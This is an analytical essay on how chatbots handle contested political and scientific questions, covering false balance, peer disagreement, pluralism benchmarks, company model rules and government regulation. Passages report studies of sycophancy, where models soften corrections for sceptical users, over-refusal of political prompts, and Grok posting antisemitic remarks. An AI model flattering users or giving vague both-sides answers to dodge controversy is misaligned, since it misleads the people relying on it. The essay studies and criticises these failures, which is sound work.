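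Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as its commitment to basic rights, don't settle it. This avoids ranking people's reasons. Hand replies, in Aldridge's summary, that the criterion limits what a state may force on people, not what a teacher may recommend. Schools rightly encourage people to eat vegetables, for example, though the state shouldn't force anyone to. Philosophers also disagree about what the public values are. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that tying the curriculum to what politically reasonable citizens accept either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. For a chatbot with users in Germany, India and Saudi Arabia, it is also unclear whose public values would apply.

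Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy defend a variant they call politically authentic. They want schools to prepare pupils for the consequential debates they will meet, even when some positions in those debates are irrational. They are partly right, because a user who has to argue with a climate sceptic needs to know what the sceptic will say. But a chatbot can describe a view, and explain why people hold it, without presenting it as credible.

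### Where the criteria come apart

The criteria agree on some disputes and disagree on others:

| Question | Behavioural: do people disagree? | Epistemic: can they do so reasonably? | Political: do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human activity warming the climate? | Yes | No | Not a question of values |
| Is a carbon tax right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who invaded Ukraine in 2022? | A few governments dispute the description | No | Not a question of values |
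| Who was to blame for the First World War? | Yes, mainly historians | Yes | Mostly yes |
| Was there genocide in Bosnia outside Srebrenica? | Yes | Yes | They condemn the killing under any name |

Climate change is a clear example of the criteria disagreeing. Whether people are warming the planet is an open question by the behavioural criterion, because many members of the public doubt it, but it is settled by the evidence. The political criterion gives no answer, because a commitment to basic rights implies nothing about the temperature of the atmosphere. Its defenders could add accepted science to the list of public values, as John Rawls did when he allowed citizens to appeal to uncontroversial scientific conclusions, but someone would still have to decide when science is controversial.

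The carbon tax is an open question by all three criteria, but economists mostly agree on one part of it. In 2011 a University of Chicago panel of leading American economists agreed overwhelmingly that taxing the carbon in fuels cuts emissions more cheaply than a collection of rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars. An answer that says "economists disagree about carbon taxes" misrepresents their views on that comparison. Whether the tax is right also depends on how much the living owe to later generations and who should bear the cost, and economists have no special authority on those questions.

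The question of who started a war also needs splitting. In March 2022, 141 states voted at the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine, 5 voted against and 35 abstained. Vladimir Putin has claimed that the West started the war and that Russia is using force to stop it. Such statements might be enough under the behavioural criterion to include the claim alongside the fact that Russian troops crossed the border, but they are not enough under the epistemic criterion. Scholars of international relations do dispute a separate question, whether NATO's expansion made the invasion more likely, and a chatbot can say so without presenting the invasion itself as uncertain.

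Historians still disagree about who was to blame for the First World War, though few people outside universities argue about it now. Fritz Fischer laid most of the blame on Germany in the 1960s, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads it across several capitals. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose scheme the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, separates disputes among experts alone from disputes between experts and a large part of the public. She reserves "maximum controversy" for disputes that combine both with strong feelings and public stakes. The dispute over 1914 is largely among experts, whereas the one over climate change is between experts and part of the public. A chatbot that answers both with "there are different views" makes them sound alike.

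Genocide is harder, because courts have disagreed about it. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the International Court of Justice did agree that the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 met this definition. States still disagree, and in 2015 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have condemned the killing as genocide.

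The International Court of Justice found in 2007 that the evidence did not establish genocide elsewhere in Bosnia. German courts had already convicted a Bosnian Serb, Nikola Jorgić, of genocide for crimes around the northern town of Doboj. The German courts read "destroy" to include breaking up a group as a social unit, whereas the UN tribunal required its physical or biological destruction. Reasonable lawyers can hold either view. But much of this disagreement is about what a legal term means, and an answer that lists "those who say it was genocide" and "those who deny it" could make readers think the killings are in doubt.

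In most of these cases, parts of the original question differ in status. Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, argues that the whole debate about the right criterion rests on false assumptions. Chatbots, at least, do not need to use one criterion for every purpose. The behavioural criterion is a fair guide to which disagreements a user may want to hear about, and the epistemic criterion is a better guide to which views a chatbot may present as credible. The epistemic criterion is less reliable on questions of value, where the chatbot should say which moral premise each view depends on.

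### False balance

In journalism, applying the behavioural criterion to a question the evidence has already settled is called false balance. It means presenting views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. In the best-known study of it, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how the leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002.

They coded 636 articles by how much attention each gave to human and natural causes of warming. Energy Daily reports that 41 per cent of the articles came from the New York Times, 29 per cent from the Washington Post, 25 per cent from the Los Angeles Times and 5 per cent from the Wall Street Journal. Of all the articles, 52.7 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. About 35 per cent presented both sides but stressed the human role.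 The rest divided almost evenly between articles that gave only the scientific view and articles that stressed doubts about it.

A coder can easily measure whether an article gives opposing views equal attention, without judging anyone's motives. But equal attention is an imperfect sign of false balance, because an article could spend half its length on a sceptic's claim in order to refute it.

The study's second figure is more questionable. According to ScienceBlog, 78 per cent of the articles gave "balanced" coverage of what to do about warming, with proposals ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory, and the researchers treated this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the press had a false-balance problem on the science, but rightly objects that the study confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do. Climate scientists can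 establish that emissions warm the planet, but choosing between voluntary and mandatory cuts also involves costs, fairness and the proper reach of government. Someone who calls every balanced answer about a carbon tax "false balance" makes the same mistake.

Newspapers have since largely corrected their coverage of the science. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in five countries between 2005 and 2019. Nine in ten reported the human contribution accurately, Lucy McAllister told Cosmos in *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased*, although historically conservative papers were significantly less accurate. Language models learn from text of both periods, so the old articles could still influence them, but we can't infer how much from newspaper counts.

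False balance can mislead even readers who know where the experts stand. In Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), all participants saw a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between issues with and without a strong consensus, and were less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide policy. A chatbot that writes "most experts agree" and then gives each side a paragraph of equal length may therefore weaken readers' sense of that agreement. OpenAI's rule that its models should give each view attention in proportion to its support is one attempt to avoid this.

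### What disagreement should do to confidence

A question passes the epistemic criterion when informed people who have looked at the same evidence still disagree. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally good at judging the evidence. Philosophers dispute how much each peer should change their view on learning that the other disagrees.

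In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill equally. They have equally good records at mental arithmetic, but one calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a general version of this position, known as the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before calculating, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, either was as likely to be right. On this view, learning which answer is their own gives neither friend a reason to change that estimate.

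Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.2 for some claim. One person reads it correctly and says 0.2, while a peer misreads it and says 0.8. On a simple version of the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5, as if they had equally good grounds for their answers. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly argues that people should respond to their total evidence, which includes both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees, so the person who said 0.2 should usually move less.

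A defender of equal weight can reply that the person who judged correctly doesn't know it. Both people feel equally sure, and their disagreement is a sign that one of them has made a mistake. This seems right for the restaurant bill, where neither person can see the other's arithmetic but both can redo their own. Kelly's view looks stronger when both can inspect the evidence, as with satellite images of a massacre. On either view, a peer's dissent is some evidence, and neither view supports only reporting the two opinions, since even equal weight yields a single probability.

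Political disputes rarely fit the model of two peers. Elga discusses two people who disagree about abortion and about many connected moral and factual questions. Neither has reason to regard the other as equally reliable on abortion, since each thinks the other is wrong about most of what bears on it, so the equal weight view doesn't require them to meet in the middle. Similarly, people who disagree about who provoked a war tend to disagree about related questions, such as which newspapers lie, and may each deny that the other is a peer.

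Disagreement among the public is usually weaker evidence than disagreement among experts, for reasons that a simple model makes clear. Suppose each person is right about a yes/no question with probability a, independently of the others, and that k people say yes and m say no. Then:

odds of yes after hearing them = odds before × (a / (1 − a))^(k − m)

If ten experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time split eight to two, the odds that the majority is right rise by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096. If ten members of the public who are each right 55 per cent of the time split the same way, the odds rise by a factor of only about 3.3. If the eight took their opinion from one television channel and the two took theirs from another, equally reliable one, the group holds only two independent opinions, which cancel out and leave the odds unchanged.

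The 4,096 shouldn't be taken literally, because experts read the same papers and often had the same teachers. Political pressure can also make their stated opinions less informative. Russia made it a crime in 2022 to spread "false information" about its army, so a Russian historian's public support for the official account is little evidence of what that historian would conclude freely. A chatbot that counts opinions about a war should give less weight to those that people would have had to express whether or not they were true.

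The public is sometimes at least as informative as experts. People who lived through a bombardment know things about it that a professor abroad does not. On questions of value there may be no experts, and citizens' opinions are then relevant in their own right, for instance to whether a policy could win consent.

### Covering every view

Some AI researchers want models to represent the range of human opinion instead of settling on one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways of doing this. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers in one response. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. A steerable model can answer from a particular perspective on request, such as a Catholic or libertarian one. A distributionally pluralistic model gives different answers when asked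 the same question repeatedly, in the proportions in which some population holds them.

The list of views that chatbots often give is an attempt at Overton pluralism. Distributional pluralism would suit a researcher who uses a model to simulate an opinion survey, but it would serve most individual users badly. If 30 per cent of a country thinks its enemy started a war, three users in ten would get that answer without knowing that the model would give others a different one. Distributional pluralism would also invalidate the repeated-sampling test of faithful uncertainty, because the variation in answers would reflect disagreement in the population and not the model's uncertainty.

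The requirements of Overton pluralism depend on what counts as a "reasonable" answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Because an answer needs to meet only one of these criteria, the epistemic or the behavioural, a popular falsehood could qualify.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a measurement in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who gave their own views on contested questions and rated how well the answers of eight models represented those views. The researchers grouped participants with similar opinions. A model's score on a question is the share of these groups that its answer represents adequately:

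score = groups represented / all groups

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means every group found its view in the answer. That is surprisingly low, given their reputation for listing all sides. One possible reason is that a long list can still omit people's actual views, or describe them in words they wouldn't use. A participant who opposes a carbon tax because fuel is already unaffordable may not feel represented by "some raise concerns about economic impacts".

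The score has a serious flaw as a training target, though. Adding another view to an answer can raise the score by covering another group, and the formula never lowers the score for it. Suppose the participants fall into five groups on the causes of climate change, and one of them denies any human role. An answer that accurately covers the other four scores 0.8. Adding a paragraph that presents the denial as equally credible raises the score to 1. Including conspiracy theories about who benefits from a war can raise the score in the same way, if enough participants believe them to form a group.

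In practice, some participants might feel less well represented by a very long answer and rate it slightly lower, but that would penalize clutter rather than error. A search that returns every document in a library finds all the relevant ones, so search engineers also measure precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant. A benchmark of pluralism likewise needs to measure whether an answer includes too much, as well as whether it leaves people out. It could deduct points for including views that the evidence has ruled out or for giving a fringe view as much weight as a well-supported one.

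### Do models fall into false balance?

Models often tailor answers to what a user seems to want (sycophancy), so one would expect a user who doubts climate science to get a more "balanced" answer about it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some were about an established finding, and others presented a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept each question the same but varied whether the user added nothing, expressed concern about the topic, or expressed mild or strong scepticism. The version with concern was a control, because it should also have changed the answers if models were responding to strong feelings of any kind.

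None of the models shifted to false balance when a sceptic asked a single question about climate change. Llama became more assertive, and its rate of phrases asserting the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185 on the study's scale. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 with a somewhat softer tone, and Mistral's hardly changed. Concern alone had almost no effect. An independent judge, shown pairs of Llama's answers to the same question, judged the one written for the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This difference is real but much smaller than the near-tripling of phrases suggests.

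Becoming firmer about warming with someone who doubts it isn't necessarily good calibration. The evidence is the same whoever asks, so a model's confidence should be too. The model may be giving more of the case for the finding because a doubter needs to hear it, or it may be automatically contradicting the user. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

The exceptions are more worrying. When sceptical users put forward myths about vaccines, Llama's rebuttals weakened slightly, by 0.050 on the same scale, although Qwen's responses to vaccine scepticism were about as firm as its responses on climate. Cheon also ran five-turn conversations about climate change in which the user became steadily more sceptical and ended in conspiracy theories. Llama's average assertiveness barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of established fact weakened by 0.38 while its corrections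 of myths strengthened by 0.50.

Cheon also trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72 per cent of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed steady because it largely failed to register the scepticism, and calls this accidental robustness. Mistral did start to react in the longer conversations, which fits this explanation. But Qwen, Cheon's example of active robustness, lost the most assertiveness over those same five turns, so registering the user's doubt evidently did not protect it.

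The study supports only limited conclusions about the chatbots most people use. Its models have seven or eight billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. It relies mainly on counting phrases, because the automated judge that rated false balance from 0 to 3 scored nearly every answer close to zero. The long conversations used only a modest number of questions. Cheon also reports 135,000 responses, but the breakdown given, three models by three subjects by 22,500 conditions, comes to 202,500.

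Most importantly for political questions, the main results cover only settled science, and Cheon set the value-laden questions aside. A model could avoid false balance on evolution, where its training text is full of firm statements, and still show it when asked about the causes of a war.

Surveys of experts would allow a more demanding test. The Chicago panel regularly asks economists whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are, and the TRIP project at William & Mary surveys scholars of international relations. A researcher could put the same questions to a chatbot and compare the weight it gives each view with the share of experts who hold it. The chatbot would show false balance if it treated both sides equally when nine in ten experts agree, and overconfidence if it gave a firm verdict when they split evenly. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. They would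 work better for economics than for wars, because scholars in Washington, Moscow and Delhi may divide quite differently over the same invasion, in which case the choice of whom to survey would largely determine which answers count as balanced.

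## What developers and governments ask models to do

Companies that build chatbots face the same choice of criteria when they write rules for their models. Several publish those rules, and governments have begun to add their own. Most of the rules call for balance on some questions and plain answers on others, but they differ on which questions should get which treatment.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

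OpenAI (2025) sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public document on how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. OpenAI has revised the document since the October 2025 edition cited here, most recently in August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to the rules on objectivity.

Those rules separate factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, a model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly answer that these practices are wrong.

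Where a topic has several significant perspectives, the model should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its answer among them in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This rule combines the behavioural and epistemic criteria but includes no method for resolving conflicts between them. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's people believe that the enemy bombed a hospital, but the claim has a 5 per cent chance of being true, given the evidence. If a model averages the two figures, the claim gets 22.5 per cent of the answer. If it multiplies the two figures for each view and rescales the results to total 100 per cent, the claim gets about 3 per cent. Both are defensible readings of the rule, and it is also unclear whose acceptance counts.

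OpenAI warns against false neutrality and says a model should answer without excessive qualifications where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. In one example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and OpenAI marks the reply that this is a complex question with many perspectives as a violation. Yet it approves an answer that calls affirmative action "a complex topic". Whether this hedge is appropriate therefore depends on whether the dispute is real. The question about tall people is an easy case, and it gives no guidance on harder ones, where the evidence favours one side without being conclusive.

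A model can also break the rules by omission. OpenAI lists selective emphasis, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as possible ways of steering a user. Its example is a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. One unacceptable answer is a refusal to discuss it. Another describes the square's monuments and national celebrations but leaves out the 1989 massacre, which OpenAI says "evades the point of the question". A list of companies that earned more from a war could miss the point in the same way if the user wanted to know who had caused the war.

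"Who benefits from this war?" doesn't fit neatly into either of OpenAI's classes. It contains several factual questions, including whether a party wanted the war, which a model could easily mistake for a moral question because the answer implies blame. A model that treats the whole question as moral will describe perspectives and take no stance, even on the parts that evidence could settle. The exception for human rights violations doesn't solve this, because it requires a model to condemn genocide without giving a way to decide whether the killings in a particular war were genocide.

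The August 2026 edition clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help models answer accusatory questions such as "Who is profiting from keeping this war going?", because they can examine the accusation without taking a moral position.

### When OpenAI's models should hedge

The Model Spec ranks the possible outcomes when a model may be wrong, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Describing both sides without a verdict arguably counts as no answer, which would rank it below a hedged right answer.

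The ranking alone doesn't determine how often to hedge. Suppose the outcomes are worth 1, h, 0, −w and −c in that order, with h between 0 and 1 and c larger than w. If the probability of being right is p, a confident answer has a higher expected value than a hedged one when

p(1 − h) > (1 − p)(c − w)

With h = 0.6, w = 0.5 and c = 2, a confident answer is better than a hedged one only if p is above about 0.79, and a hedged answer is better than none if p is above about 0.45. If c, the penalty for a confident error, is 5 instead of 2, the first threshold rises to about 0.92. OpenAI doesn't publish such values, so two models could both follow the ranking and hedge at very different rates.

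OpenAI also tells models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them, and to express doubt in ordinary language such as "I think" or "It might be". This makes conversation more natural, but a model could follow the rule and express its doubt more precisely by writing "likely" or "very unlikely", as American intelligence analysts do.

OpenAI's Model Spec lists historical counterfactuals, which have no definitive answer, among the causes of uncertainty. A model is therefore justified in hedging on whether Russia would have invaded Ukraine under different Western policies. But if it has a leading guess, it should still give an estimate, because the Model Spec advises models to state such guesses and signal their doubt.

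In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the model pick a side in a debate, and the approved reply is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. The reply is plainly a joke, but a model that learned to do this on political questions would give random verdicts when pressed. Researchers then couldn't use repeated sampling to measure how consistent the model's answers are when it tries to give its best assessment.

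### Who can change the defaults

The Model Spec makes objectivity a default that users and developers can override. It uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models. A developer can tell a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the application's users may not know about the instruction. A one-sided answer from a third-party chatbot may therefore come from its system prompt.

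The defaults also differ in how easily they can be overridden. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction should override objectivity, so that a model's factual stance does not change with the tone of a conversation. But the rule that no topic is off limits and the rule about expressing uncertainty are guidelines, which context can override without an instruction. On paper, then, context alone can justify avoiding a sensitive topic, but not taking a side on it. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

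OpenAI has also become more willing to let its models argue for a position. The first Model Spec, from 2024, listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours. The October 2025 edition still tells models not to persuade on their own initiative, but if a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, the model should make the case for taxes. Users can therefore ask for a one-sided argument instead of a balanced answer, but such an argument is advocacy and doesn't show which side the evidence favours.

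### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes at length the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. It relies more on judgment than on fixed rules, and calibration is one of its explicit standards. Claude should convey no more or less confidence than it has, even if this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. In questions about wars, official bodies are often parties to the dispute.

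Anthropic also rejects what it calls epistemic cowardice, meaning deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or placate people, but it allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself. Claude can follow both rules if it is open about what it leaves out, for example by saying "I would rather not give a view on who was to blame." If it instead said "Responsibility is complex and contested," readers might mistake its decision to withhold a view for a claim about the evidence.

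Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent mainly because so many people use it. One person who nudges friends towards a political view has little effect on society, but a chatbot that nudges millions of users the same way could make opinions more uniform. This is a good reason for a chatbot not to volunteer its view on abortion, but a weaker reason for it to be vague about facts. Millions of vague answers can also mislead people, for instance by making a well-supported finding look doubtful. Anthropic partly agrees, since it still wants Claude to point out that some claims are false.

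Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, err towards balanced information and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support.

The instructions require accuracy on every topic, so they don't permit false balance. But "consensus", like OpenAI's "acceptance", could mean agreement among experts or among the public. On climate change, for example, scientists have reached a consensus but the American public has not.

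Models are also told to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, which is harder to do for wars than for domestic policy. "Invasion" is a loaded word to the Russian government, which called the attack on Ukraine a "special military operation". "Conflict" offends fewer people but omits who attacked whom. If the neutral word leaves out a relevant fact, the instruction to be accurate should take priority.

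OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ most on how much space each view should get. OpenAI wants attention to be proportionate. Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. Equal depth makes sense when one user asks for an essay in favour of a carbon tax and another asks for an essay against it. But within a single answer about what causes global warming, it would give a rejected view as much space as the accepted finding, and Koehler's experiment suggests that this can weaken readers' sense that experts agree.

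### How a character trait becomes a reward

Anthropic also trains Claude on written character traits. Its 2025 post quotes seven about politics, from a set the company has used since early 2024. Each is a first-person statement, such as "I try to discuss political topics as objectively and fairly as possible".

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a message, and each response receives a score for how closely it fits the trait described in one of these statements. In Anthropic's 2024 account of the method, the model ranked its own responses. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough repetitions, the model tends to show the trait without seeing the statement.

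A trait written for value disputes could produce verdict avoidance if training also rewarded it on factual questions:

| Trait, in short | Factual question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal | Are people warming the climate? | Americans may hear the accurate answer as liberal, so a vaguer one fits the trait better |
| No personal opinions on topics such as immigration or gun control | Do immigrants commit more crime than citizens? | The topic is sensitive, so the model treats a statistical finding as an opinion |
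| Explain different perspectives instead of defending only one political side | Did a tax cut pay for itself? | Two partisan accounts replace the best estimate |
| Present data without suggesting that users need to change their mindset | Who is profiting from keeping this war going? | The model supplies figures but leaves the accusation unchallenged |

The size of the effect would depend on what else training rewards. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0.6 for political neutrality, while a vaguer one scores 0.7 for accuracy and 1 for neutrality. If the total reward is accuracy plus λ times neutrality, the vaguer answer gets the higher reward only when λ is above 0.75. Below that, the trait does no harm on this question.

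A safer trait for Claude is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. That condition should exclude settled facts. The trait about immigration and gun control instead identifies sensitive questions by topic, even though every such topic includes some questions with clear answers.

These risks follow from the wording, and Anthropic's post doesn't report how Claude would answer without each trait. Anthropic calls character training experimental and revises the traits regularly. In the constitution, which it treats as the final authority, Anthropic also asks Claude to point out things that people may not want to hear, which works against the last trait in the table.

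Anthropic also gives Claude political instructions through its system prompt, and says these can make a substantial difference but are not foolproof. Businesses that build on Claude can choose different instructions, so the same model may be more opinionated in their products than in Anthropic's own chatbot.

### xAI, Meta and Google

Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a prompt from July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line the same month, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X.

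The condition that claims be well substantiated is reasonable in principle, and closer to the epistemic criterion than much of what other companies wrote. But xAI also told Grok in its prompts to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Much of what outsiders know about a war comes from journalists, and separating their reporting from their viewpoints takes judgment. A general presumption against the media could therefore change which claims Grok treats as substantiated.

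Meta's 2025 suggested system prompt for its Llama 4 models tells them not to refuse political prompts and allows them to help users express their opinions. It addresses refusal, which is only one way of avoiding a verdict. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, even with Meta's prompt, Llama 4 refused more often than any other model tested.

Google says publicly that Gemini should give a balanced range of views on contested political topics unless the user asks for a particular one. In 2024, a year of major elections, it also limited the election questions Gemini would answer, to reduce the risk of misinformation. OpenAI's rules describe avoiding a topic only because it is controversial as "itself a form of agenda".

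### The American order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, and sets two principles for them.

The order's first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate on factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Public disagreement alone would therefore not justify hedging. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. That choice is political, and suppliers may learn more from it than from the general principle about what officials will object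 to.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Suppliers must provide at least:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a model card or similar summary of how they built and tested the system
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the two principles

Agencies can ask for more, including details of system prompts and tests for bias. Contracts must include the principles, and a supplier that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay for removing its system.

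Most of this is documentation, which can show what a company intended and which tests it ran, but not whether a particular answer about Ukraine or Gaza is well calibrated. The order might nevertheless encourage hedging. Officials can easily spot a partisan verdict and complain about it, but an answer that lists both sides gives them less to object to, even if the evidence favours one. A supplier worried about its contract may therefore prefer to list both sides, although false balance conflicts with the truth-seeking principle.

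However, political pressure can't be the original source of the developers' rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was highlighting its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic had been training on the relevant traits since early 2024, and OpenAI's first Model Spec already told models to assume an objective point of view. The campaign may have led companies to publicise and test their neutrality more.

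### China's approved and forbidden answers

China regulates all chatbots available to its public, not just those its government buys. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The law therefore treats some questions as closed, regardless of the evidence or public opinion. A balanced account of the arguments for and against Taiwan's independence, which would be normal under American companies' rules, could count as undermining national unity.

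A technical standard from 2024 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first bank and at most 5 per cent of the second. The second bank has to cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a developer can't comply by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The developer has to teach the model which ones to answer and what an acceptable answer contains.

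The American order and the Chinese rules both treat some content as ideological and some as neutral. But an American company that loses a federal contract can still sell the same chatbot to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that breaks the content rules can lose the right to offer its chatbot to the public. OpenAI's model answer about Tiananmen Square, which describes the massacre and its censorship in China, would be unacceptable there. Still, the rules don't determine every answer Chinese models give about foreign affairs.

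### From a rule to an answer

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current models, so training may not have caught up with the latest edition. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons can behave differently when the questions change.

The most direct published evidence on whether OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec comes from OpenAI. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used language models to help write 596 test prompts covering 225 of its clauses. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec and a short marking guide. A response counted as compliant if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per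 cent.

The rise since GPT-4o is too large to be chance, though it partly reflects the test's use of rules written after the older models were trained. The difference between 89 and 87 per cent could be due to chance, given 596 prompts. More importantly, the test has fewer than three prompts per clause on average. If a clause on political objectivity has three prompts, a single failure lowers its score by 33 points, so the overall figures are very weak evidence of how models answer questions about blame for a war. The prompts are also simple everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

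Another weakness is grading by a model from the same company, since both models may have learned the same misreading of a rule. *SpecEval* (2025) deliberately takes the specification, the model under test and the judge from one developer. This makes failures hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding, but passes are less informative, because a judge that also mistakes a both-sides answer for objectivity would approve it.

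OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec. For example, a chatbot might list both sides of a settled question, even though the Spec calls for a plain answer, because the people who rated its earlier answers preferred such lists.

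## How training on human preferences rewards balanced lists

Raters could unintentionally teach a chatbot to list both sides. If they disagree about politics, a list of both sides may annoy the fewest of them, and training would then make the chatbot write more lists. Whether this happens depends on what raters like and how developers turn their choices into a reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

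In the usual method, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the choices in the data most probable.

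Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot, because otherwise training can find strange answers that score well for no good reason. With the penalty, training aims at

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × e^(r(a)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the reward change the chatbot more. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, aims at the same result but trains the chatbot directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

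### Two camps of raters

Suppose raters split into two equal camps over a political question. A one-sided answer gets approval from 80 per cent of the camp it favours and 30 per cent of the other, while a balanced answer gets approval from 70 per cent of each. If answers are scored by average approval, the balanced answer scores 70 per cent and the one-sided answer 55, even though one camp likes the one-sided answer better.

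If a share s of the raters belongs to the camp that the one-sided answer favours, its average approval is

0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.5s

which reaches 70 per cent when s is 0.8. Balance therefore pays until four raters in five are on the same side.

This calculation does not depend on whether the answer is true. If 60 per cent of raters accept that people are warming the climate, a plain statement of that finding averages 60 per cent approval and scores lower than a balanced answer, so training rewards false balance. If 85 per cent accept it, the plain statement averages 72.5 per cent and scores higher. A falsehood that 85 per cent of raters believed would also score higher. Evidence affects the reward only by changing what raters approve of. If raters were evenly split, the doubters' approval of the plain statement would have to double, from 30 to 60 per cent, for it to match the balanced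 answer.

For questions about wars, training would reward a balanced list if the developer recruited raters from both sides of the conflict. If nearly all the raters blamed the same government, an answer that also blamed it would earn a higher reward than the list.

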